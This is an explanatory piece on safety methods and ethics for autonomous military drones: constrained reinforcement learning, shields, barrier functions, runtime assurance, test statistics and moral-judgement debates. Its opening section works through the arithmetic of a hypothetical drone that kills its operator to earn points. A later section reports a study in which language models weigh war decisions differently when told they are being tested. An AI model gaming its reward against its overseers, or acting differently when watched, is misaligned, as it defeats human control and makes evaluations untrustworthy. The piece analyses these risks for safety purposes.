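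No such simulation took place. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and The War Zone added his correction to its report of the talk. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* also quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

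Suppose each missile site is worth 100 points and the operator refuses three strikes out of ten. A policy that obeys earns 700 points, while one that kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites earns 1,000. If the engineers add a 200-point penalty for harming the operator, the second policy still earns 800. A 500-point penalty makes obedience the better choice with ten sites. But with 40 sites and 12 refusals, obedience earns 2,800 points and killing the operator still earns 3,500 after the penalty.

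Delay also weakens a penalty. If γ is 0.99 per second, a 1,000-point penalty that arrives five minutes after an action counts, when the policy chooses that action, for 1,000 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 49 points, which is less than the value of one missile site.

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that punishing unsafe actions during training doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. An exactly optimal policy would avoid actions that carried an enormous penalty, but training only approximates that policy, and it does so worst in situations that rarely came up in the simulator.

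Hamilton's story also depends on what the drone may do when the operator doesn't respond. Killing the operator earns points only if the drone may fire whenever no refusal arrives. If every strike needs approval, killing the operator earns nothing, because a dead operator can't approve a strike. A drone that may attack once jamming has cut its link is in much the same position. If operators in training could veto its strikes only while the link worked, it might learn to fly towards the jamming.

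### A limit on the average

Engineers can keep the limit out of the reward altogether. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost cₜ as well as a reward, and training has to solve this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over all the ways a mission could unfold, and d is the highest cost the designers will accept. The limit d stays the same no matter how many launchers a policy destroys.

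The limit still applies only to the average. Suppose a mission has a cost of 1 if the drone enters a no-fly zone around the hospital and 0 if it doesn't, with no discounting, and the limit d is 0.01. A policy that enters the zone on one mission in 100 complies, and over 1,000 missions it will enter about ten times. A policy that never enters the zone in clear weather but does so on one foggy mission in ten also complies if at most a tenth of missions are foggy, even though the risk to the hospital on a foggy day is ten times the limit.

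Setting d to zero allows no violations, since costs can't be negative, but that limit may be impossible to meet or verify. If a freak gust could push the drone into the zone under any policy, no policy meets the limit. Training also estimates the average cost from a finite number of simulated missions, so it can't distinguish zero from one in a million. Many training methods turn the constraint back into a penalty, which they raise until the estimated cost falls below d.

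An average also fits the law badly because the ban on excessive civilian harm applies to each attack. A strike that causes excessive harm is illegal even if the nine before it were careful.

### Shields

To enforce a limit on every flight, engineers can put separate software between the learned policy and the motors. Alshiekh and colleagues call theirs a shield. They build it from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". An order to stay away from the hospital becomes:

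G(distance to hospital ≥ 300 m)

Checking this condition at each moment isn't enough, because the drone may still be outside the zone but moving too fast to stop before entering it. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 100-litre water tank. Its inlet valve can let in 2 litres a second and, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

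To construct a shield, a computer treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The surroundings may make any move that a simplified model of the world permits, including the worst one. The computer finds the winning region W, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the surroundings do. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows these actions:

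{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

The symbol δ(g, l, a) stands for the state that follows action a. For the water tank, the whole game has 602 states.

Suppose a shield for the drone works in one-second steps, and in each step the drone either keeps its speed or slows by 4 m/s. Braking from 20 m/s to a stop takes 18 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 50 m. If the drone is 65 m from the boundary, another second at 20 m/s would leave only 45 m, so the shield removes the option "keep speed" and leaves "brake".

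The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. Either way, it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in the model. It can operate during training, so the program can experiment without breaking the limit. But if the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the result earns a good reward, the policy may learn to keep choosing the unsafe action. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. A commander who switched it off for one mission would be relying on a policy that had never needed to stay within the limit by itself.

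Equations of continuous motion describe an aircraft's flight more precisely than a few hundred separate states can. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a method that uses such equations. In this method, engineers prove that a model of the controller is safe, and a tool called ModelPlex automatically turns the model into a program that checks each action during operation.

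### Control barrier functions

A shield that picks from a list can make a drone brake abruptly. A control barrier function lets software adjust the commands gradually. It is a function h of the drone's state x, such as its position and speed, and the state counts as safe when h(x) is zero or more. A filter then solves this problem many times a second:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)

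The learned controller proposes the command u_nom, and the filter finds the closest command u that satisfies the condition. Here f describes how the state changes without commands, B describes the effect of commands, and the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The number α sets how fast the drone may approach the limit. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states that if h is a valid control barrier function, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

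Some earlier methods did not let h decrease at all, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calls too restrictive inside the safe set. Under such a rule, a drone 5 km from the hospital could never move closer to it.

In the simplest case, h is the distance to the boundary. If the drone flies straight at the boundary at speed v, h shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × distance. With α at 0.2 per second, the drone may fly at up to 20 m/s when it is 100 m away, 10 m/s at 50 m and 2 m/s at 10 m, so it can keep getting closer to the boundary but never cross it.

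α has to suit the drone's brakes. At 0.2, the hardest braking is 0.2 × 20 = 4 m/s², at the start. At 0.4, the filter would allow 20 m/s until the drone was 50 m away and then require braking at 8 m/s². If the drone could manage only 4 m/s², the filter would have no solution at that point. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to check in advance where such conflicts can occur in systems with linear equations. For this drone, engineers could avoid the conflict by subtracting the braking distance, so that h = distance − v²/8. Full braking then always satisfies the condition.

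### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses a monitor and a backup controller, both simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned controller flies the drone until the monitor detects that a limit is close. In its basic form, the rule is:

u = u_backup if h(x) ≤ ε, otherwise u = u_learned

Here ε is a small safety margin. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why h can't just be the distance to an obstacle. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed, but no driver could prevent the crash. The monitor has to detect whether the backup manoeuvre can still work, and one way is to simulate it repeatedly from the vehicle's current state as the vehicle moves.

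The idea has already saved a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to under 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so verifying the monitor doesn't get harder as the neural network grows, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If that controller performs badly, the monitor might keep turning the drone back from boundaries for its full two hours.

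Switching controllers suddenly can disrupt a flight. Guardrails, a system that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe, blends the two sets of commands instead:

u = (1 − λ) · u_learned + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

The value of h comes from simulating the backup manoeuvre, and β determines how early the backup takes effect. With an illustrative β of 0.05 per metre, the backup has less than 1 per cent of the control at a margin of 100 m, 37 per cent at 20 m and full control at zero.

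### Stopping before a no-fly boundary

Suppose the launcher drone's orders also forbid it to fly within 300 m of the hospital. It is heading straight for that boundary at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its braking distance is v² ÷ 2a, or 400 ÷ 8 = 50 m. If the software and motors take half a second to respond, the drone covers another 10 m first. Its estimate of its own position may be wrong by up to 30 m. It must therefore give the command to brake when its estimated position is 90 m from the boundary, or 390 m from the hospital.

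Now suppose the jamming also affects satellite navigation and the position error grows to 200 m.

| Part of the margin | Normal navigation | Jammed navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from 20 m/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| Half a second's delay | 10 m | 10 m |
| Position error | 30 m | 200 m |
| Distance at which the drone must act | 90 m | 260 m |

Flying slowly hardly helps, because the position error now makes up most of the margin. At 5 m/s the drone would still have to act about 206 m from the boundary. If the same margin applies to the edges of the 10 km by 10 km search area, the area where the drone can fly freely at 20 m/s shrinks from about 96 km² to 90 km². At that speed, the drone could no longer pass through a 500 m gap between two no-fly zones.

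The danger is much greater if the monitor doesn't detect the change. It will still use an error of 30 m, so it won't act until the drone appears to be 90 m outside the boundary. The drone may actually be 110 m inside by then, and it needs another 60 m to stop, which would leave it 130 m from the hospital.

Widening the margin when the error grows may also be too late. A drone that appears to be 150 m outside the boundary is safe with an error of 30 m, but with an error of 200 m it may already be 50 m inside. Planners could assume the worst error from take-off and accept the smaller area, or they could work out how fast the error can grow. If it grows by 1 m per second after the satellite signal is lost, it takes 170 seconds to grow from 30 m to 200 m, which gives the drone time to move away from the boundary.

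### What the guarantees assume

All these methods need a correct model of the drone. If a heavier warhead reduces its braking to 3 m/s², its stopping distance increases to 67 m and the 90 m margin becomes 17 m too short. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees become invalid when a real system departs significantly from its model. This limit is explicit in the construction of a shield, where the controller wins the game if the surroundings do something that the model rules out, even if the drone then breaks the specification.

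The methods also assume a limit on disturbances. A proof that covers winds of up to 10 m/s doesn't apply in a stronger wind. Engineers can choose a higher limit, but every increase makes the drone keep farther from its boundaries.

Sensor readings have to be accurate to within a stated error. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can shift the drone's estimated position by kilometres while the receiver still shows high accuracy. Even without an enemy, navigation errors seldom have a firm maximum. If the error exceeds 30 m once in 1,000 readings, the "hard" limit at the boundary is only very likely to hold.

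Finally, the drone must have a safe fallback. A multirotor can stop and hover, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, but only until the battery or fuel runs low. A proof that treats hovering as safe indefinitely doesn't cover what happens after that.

### Why the box is easier than the civilians

An order to stay inside the search area meets these conditions fairly well. The drone can measure its position and speed and use physics to predict where it will go next, and engineers can express the order as h(x) ≥ 0.

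Nobody can write such a function for "do not attack civilians". Civilian status isn't a physical quantity like position, and no equation of motion predicts when it will change.

Holding fire always satisfies the order, so it works as a fallback. Proving that the drone will comply is harder if it may sometimes attack, because the proof then needs a premise that connects camera images with people's legal status. Only recognition tests can provide evidence for that premise.

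Engineers can prove a related statement about the software:

G(strike → estimated probability of a launcher ≥ 0.95)

This proof shows that the drone never strikes when the estimate is below 95 per cent. Like the proofs about governors, it doesn't show that the estimate is right. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise such a drone as "formally verified", and a buyer could easily assume that the estimate had been verified too.

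An order to strike only in an area without civilians can be a better substitute, because engineers can prove that the drone obeys it, subject to the usual assumptions. But the order protects civilians only while they stay out of the area. Even perfect recognition wouldn't protect a cyclist who comes round a corner too late for the drone to stop. A drone that approaches at 20 m/s and needs 60 m to react and stop can't break off in the last three seconds.

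### A theorem about programs that judge programs

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out a machine that always acts morally. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) bases such an argument on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

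To prove this, suppose an algorithm A could always determine whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program A′ that takes any program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, A′ runs for ever, and if it is no, A′ stops. Now give A′ its own code. If it stops, A must have returned yes, so A′ runs for ever. If it runs for ever, A must have returned no, so A′ stops. Both cases are contradictory, so A can't exist.

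Englert and colleagues apply this to a variant of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway railway trolley. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the complete code. A robot must detain her if any input would make the software send a trolley into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The code contains all the information needed to decide correctly, but no algorithm can do so for every possible program.

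Englert and colleagues prove that allowing only programs that are certain to finish quickly doesn't solve the problem. Even if a program always finishes within c · n + c steps on an input of length n, for some fixed number c, no algorithm can always determine whether some input makes it reach a particular instruction. To show this, they take any program B and build a second program that, on an input of length n, runs B for n steps and reaches the chosen instruction only if B has stopped by then. Some input leads to that instruction exactly when B eventually stops, so a general test for dangerous instructions would also solve the halting problem.

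In the military version of the scenario, a drone lands on suspicious vehicles and inspects their autopilot software. It must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Any such drone will misjudge some programs or fail to reach a decision about them.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Its inspector is equivalent to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and must be right about every possible program, on inputs of any length. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in which the inspector fails "might or might not be rare", and they do not claim that humans would do better.

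The theorem also doesn't prevent engineers from proving something about a particular program, especially one they wrote with a proof in mind. Englert and colleagues favour a ban on autonomous weapons, but they also recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check, which would make no sense if undecidability ruled out all such proofs. A drone that is allowed to hold fire when it reaches no decision can avoid wrongful attacks, though it will miss some lawful ones.

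The launcher drone doesn't inspect anyone's code, so the theorem has little bearing on it. Another of the paper's examples is closer to its situation. A bystander shoots a saboteur who is pulling a railway switch, without knowing that the switch has rusted solid and the trolley cannot turn. Like the drone when it can't see whether a bus is empty, the bystander lacks a fact that more computing power would not supply.

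### Learned pilots in a real jet

The best-documented flights by learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified to test flight software. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that four developers had flown different AI programs on it with a safety pilot aboard. According to Defense One (2024), the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

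The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes. The jets came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles (1,930 km) an hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely, and that asking who won missed this purpose.

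Before the flights, the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added them before live flights. Until then, the AI could win with a turn that would have broken a real aircraft.

The conditions for such tests are strict. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined plans to fly a neural-network controller under runtime assurance on the X-62A or a Learjet. The aircraft would fly in clear weather, use only part of its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, and stay within an altitude band that ruled out hitting the ground. The team would plan every scenario beforehand and evaluate it in simulation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A also lacks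 real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Its flights are good evidence that a learned controller can handle a fast jet under supervision, but they provide almost no evidence about whether one can find the right target under jamming.

Researchers have also combined a learned pilot with a formal limit, though only in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier-function filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In the test, a detailed model of the X-62A flew towards another aircraft so that the filter had to make it swerve.

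Singletary and colleagues published the newest detailed flight results in March 2026, from tests of Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands and tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 m), a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,920 m) and a geofence, which is a boundary stored in software. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn of 180 degrees. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and geofence.

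The jet slightly exceeded its acceleration limits. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, four times the force of gravity, but the measured acceleration exceeded that by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands, and suggest a wider margin or a better model. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

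In principle, the filter works the same way for a learned controller as for a human, but these flights didn't test that. In earlier work, a quadrotor closer in size to the launcher drone stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a geofence, with a human giving the commands.

### How many tests are enough

Whatever engineers can't prove, they have to test, and rare errors take a great many tests to rule out. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent when p equals 1 in 10,000:

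n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

So the testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim. If each trial is a two-hour mission, 30,000 trials would take one drone almost seven years of continuous flight, or 100 drones 25 days.

By the same formula, 21 flights without a safety pilot taking over would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight. The evidence for the X-62A is weaker still, because its team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the 21 flights and so never tested one fixed system 21 times. Civil aviation requires the gravest failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, which is a strong reason to put a small, provable monitor around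 a learned controller.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real mission. Thirty thousand video frames of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 30,000. A simulator can run the full number of trials overnight, but it won't reveal any danger its designers left out, as the early dogfight simulations left out structural limits. Retraining the classifier makes it a different system, so the trials have to start again from zero.

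Even a successful test may establish less than it seems to. Suppose the launcher drone passes 30,000 trials, each with a different civilian vehicle, and its true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. On each mission in a search area with 990 such vehicles, it still has about a 9 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher.

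## Whether a machine can exercise the judgement that rules leave open

An ethical governor can check that a launcher is 320 m from the hospital, but it can't work out whether the deaths of two medics would be excessive. On a jammed drone, either a person settles such questions before launch or software settles them in flight. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that software can't supply this judgement, however good its sensors are.

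### Why rules may never be enough

Purves and colleagues argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to apply mechanically. They point out that philosophers with very different theories accept that rules need judgement. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. Brad Hooker, who judges actions by whether good rules allow them, says that even working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation.

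If the planners tell the drone to hold fire while the launcher's crew are helping civilians, they have to define "helping". Driving a farmer to safety should count, but perhaps not if the farmer is showing the crew a better firing position. Another rule could cover that case, but its terms would need interpreting too.

The thesis is about moral mistakes, such as a drone correctly counting eight bystanders but wrongly treating their deaths as acceptable. Better recognition would help a drone that mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but it wouldn't prevent a moral mistake.

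### Learning from examples instead

Machine learning may offer a way round the thesis, because a model can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then adjust with examples and ratings. The text includes military manuals, court judgments and arguments about past wars. A model might therefore learn to use the word "excessive", which nobody has defined, much as people do. Purves and colleagues had narrower machines in mind, which couldn't hold a conversation or diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms.

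They could answer that no mechanical procedure can match moral judgement, and that a trained network is still a mechanical procedure. That is a much stronger claim than the one about written rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that human brains are physical systems too. A more modest worry is that the model lacks something people rely on. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that are indispensable to human moral decisions. A model without them might repeat the verdicts common in its training text and go wrong in unfamiliar cases. Experiments can at least measure how often it chooses badly.

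### Civilian targets in simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, let language models choose targets in a simulated air war between six invented countries, with one model playing all six. On each of 14 turns, each country could take three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to launching strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

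Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He measured unlawful targeting by counting strikes on civilian targets. He measured how much civilian harm a model accepted by giving each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, based on three real attacks. These numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

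| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The number of civilian strikes varied little by region. It varied more by model, although only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant.

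These rates are far below chance. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices, and random picks would produce 42 civilian strikes per simulation. But the list of actions named every target, so faulty recognition can't explain the strikes that did occur, and one line of code forbidding civilian targets would have blocked them all. The civilian strikes are therefore failures at a task that rules handle well. The casualty figures come closer to measuring the judgement that rules leave open, but there is no agreed right answer to compare them with, and Drinkall's study had no human players. He also warns that the list may have encouraged aggression because half its actions were strikes.

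### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three. Some 2026 tests measure only whether a model can state the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best average score, at 95.4 per cent, but it chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the legal tests of proportionality and precautions, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

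*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing decisions. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for each legal principle, and three language models used the checklists to mark the recommendations.

| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
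|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three, small models that can run on a laptop, often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects such places. The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. Purves and colleagues would expect a machine to fail at such judgements, although their thesis gives little reason to expect a score as high as 92 per cent.

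These scores should be treated with some caution because the three models that did the marking were also among the nine under test. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, apparently before GPT-5.4 came out, so at least one detail is probably wrong. A high score also shows only agreement with a checklist, and anyone who thinks judgement can't be codified will doubt that a checklist can measure it.

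A model's answers can also change when the prompt mentions a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to start a war. Each prompt gave five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each set to high or low. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the ratings with an extra sentence in the prompt saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

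The extra sentence cut the models' average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest influence on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence for 12 models with it. This change was mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, and there was no clear overall increase in the relative weight of civilian victims. Chupilkin says the result doesn't establish deception, and starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target. But a force that tests a model before a mission needs it to weigh the same facts the same way during the mission, and these models weighed them differently when only one sentence changed.

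### What DARPA set out to measure

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to develop tests for autonomous weapons under a programme called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a weapon is to perform in it, including how well the weapon follows the commander's intent. DARPA asked bidders to break ethical values into parts, propose ways to score them, and build a prototype evaluation system. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

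DARPA promised to do the work in public and intended to open the tools to everyone. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the programme's length as 24 months, which would take it to about the end of 2026. DARPA's web page for the programme, *ASIMOV*, lists these aims but gives no results.

The closest thing to a published result is *REBAR* (2026), in which Diller, Barnes and colleagues tested a simulated drone. They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but several of them work for Kitware, one of the seven contractors. Their quadcopter searched for targets such as a mobile radar and marked them, a task much like the launcher mission. In 215 simulated set-ups, it was good at classifying civilians and enemy forces and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it shouldn't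 have, even in set-ups rated low in difficulty. They conclude that it shouldn't operate where bystanders are likely.

The test shows that a drone can classify bystanders correctly and still fail to take them into account. The quadcopter ran a simple search program, so better software might perform differently.

The score can also mislead a buyer who looks only at that number, because failing an easy test can raise it. A drone that passes a test earns a score equal to the difficulty of the conditions. For a group of tests, the score is the lowest among those it passed, while failures reduce a separate confidence figure. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes every test in one run and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67 per cent.

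It is also unclear how far "ethical difficulty" measures ethics. The sample table for detecting vehicles rates difficulty by time of day, rain, fog and altitude. These conditions can make a scene harder to see, but a commander can face a hard moral choice even when visibility is good.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), from the University of New South Wales, another contractor, proposes a way for a computer to weight such measures when it compares large numbers of simulated plans. The paper assumes that acceptable ethical measures already exist. It gives less weight to a measure that hardly varies, so if casualties are high in every scenario, they count for less. This is reasonable for ranking several attacks on a launcher that would each kill about eight people, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to attack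 at all, because those eight deaths are the main reason not to.

Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a commander, who picks from a few plans. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that human judgement becomes ineffectual when agents built on language models have already combined and interpreted the information. A commander who sees three plans and a casualty estimate for each can't easily tell what the software left out.

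### From text to a flying drone

The models in Drinkall's and Li's tests read typed descriptions that already identified objects such as hospitals. A drone has to recognise a hospital from images and judge distances while flying. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) covers commanding, approaching, tracking and searching, which a drone can do well without judgement about force.

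Results from related tasks are discouraging. *ARC* (2026) summarises ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark for robots that is separate from DARPA's programme despite the name. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all violated constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when they had to combine images, physics and the limits of a particular robot's body. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models directed drones in a simulated chase and had to tell hostile quadcopters from similar civilian ones. Over 80 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a drone after a civilian quadcopter 134 times, the most of the three, and stopped the fewest real intruders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better, with the highest capture rate.

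Jamming is another obstacle, because it cuts the drone off from the data centres that run the largest models. A model small enough to run on board is likely to resemble the ones at the bottom of the *WARBENCH* table, which took 27 to 31 seconds to decide on a gaming laptop. When Li and colleagues compressed these models by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, they took 17 to 20 seconds, but compliance dropped to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. A drone diving at 20 m/s covers 340 m in 17 seconds. A hovering drone could wait that long, but the answer would still usually be unlawful. Two of the three small models date from 2024, so better ones may exist, but the third, Qwen3.5-4B, was new and complied only 38.5 per cent of the time before compression.

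On this evidence, the reply to Purves and colleagues is stronger for planning staff with a data centre than for a drone without a communications link. Large learned models can apply much of the law to a written case, although none does so reliably. Nobody has shown that a model aboard a drone can judge camera images well enough to decide on a strike.

### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Purves and colleagues also object that even if engineers solved these problems and the drone made the same choices as a conscientious commander, it wouldn't act for the right reasons. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place where thought becomes practical. A commander who calls off a strike because of a bus full of people is moved by the danger to them, while the drone, on Purves and colleagues' view, only produces the same output.

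Purves and colleagues compare the drone with a soldier who joins the army out of racial hatred and with a sociopath who cannot respond to moral reasons. Each kills only lawful targets. They think we would be right to object to an army that sent such people to fight, even if their conduct were faultless. Some sociopaths will get past recruiters, but deliberately deploying large numbers of them would be more objectionable.

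Part of our unease about such soldiers is surely a fear of what they might do later, which is a concern about conduct. If their conduct is certain to be faultless, only their bad attitude is left to object to, and a machine has no attitude. In that respect it is more like a missile than a sociopath. Purves and colleagues would answer that the machine, unlike a missile, chooses whom to kill.

They allow that autonomous weapons could be acceptable despite this objection if they made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that landmines able to tell soldiers from civilians would be morally better than ordinary mines in that respect, even though such mines would not select targets for the right reasons. Their argument therefore raises the standard that a machine has to meet, and whether a machine meets it depends partly on error rates that nobody has yet measured.

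### Dignity

The dignity argument concerns the person who is killed. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified, and that an automatic process can't replace that consideration. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called in 2013 for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. He argued that a machine reduces its targets to data and leaves them nobody to appeal to for mercy.

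The usual objection is that much accepted warfare would fail the same test. An artillery crew firing at a wood may know nothing about the people in it, and a shell can't show mercy either. Asaro's supporters can reply that at least a person decided to fire at that wood. On this view, the moral line falls between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, because an operator who locks a drone on to a launcher has considered that launcher and can consider its crew.

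The launcher mission is a difficult case for the dignity argument. The drone targets vehicles rather than people, but the crew still die because software matched their vehicle to a profile. The farmer next door has a claim to dignity too, and he may care more about which weapon is least likely to kill him than about who made the decision. If the autonomous drone were clearly safer for him than artillery, it would be hard to justify to him refusing to use it for the sake of the crew's dignity. The dignity argument would have more force if the two weapons were about equally safe for him.

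### Arkin's case for better conduct

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that machines only have to obey the law of war more often than soldiers do, even if they are imperfect and lack good motives. He thinks they eventually could. Like Sassòli, he notes that a machine has no survival instinct to make it shoot early. It also doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

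The survey is good evidence that anger leads to abuse, but weaker evidence about drones. Soldiers on patrol and at checkpoints had daily contact with civilians. An autonomous drone more often replaces a pilot who is kilometres away and whose life is not in danger. Remote crews still make mistakes, but one cause of the 2021 Kabul strike was confirmation bias, which doesn't depend on fear or anger.

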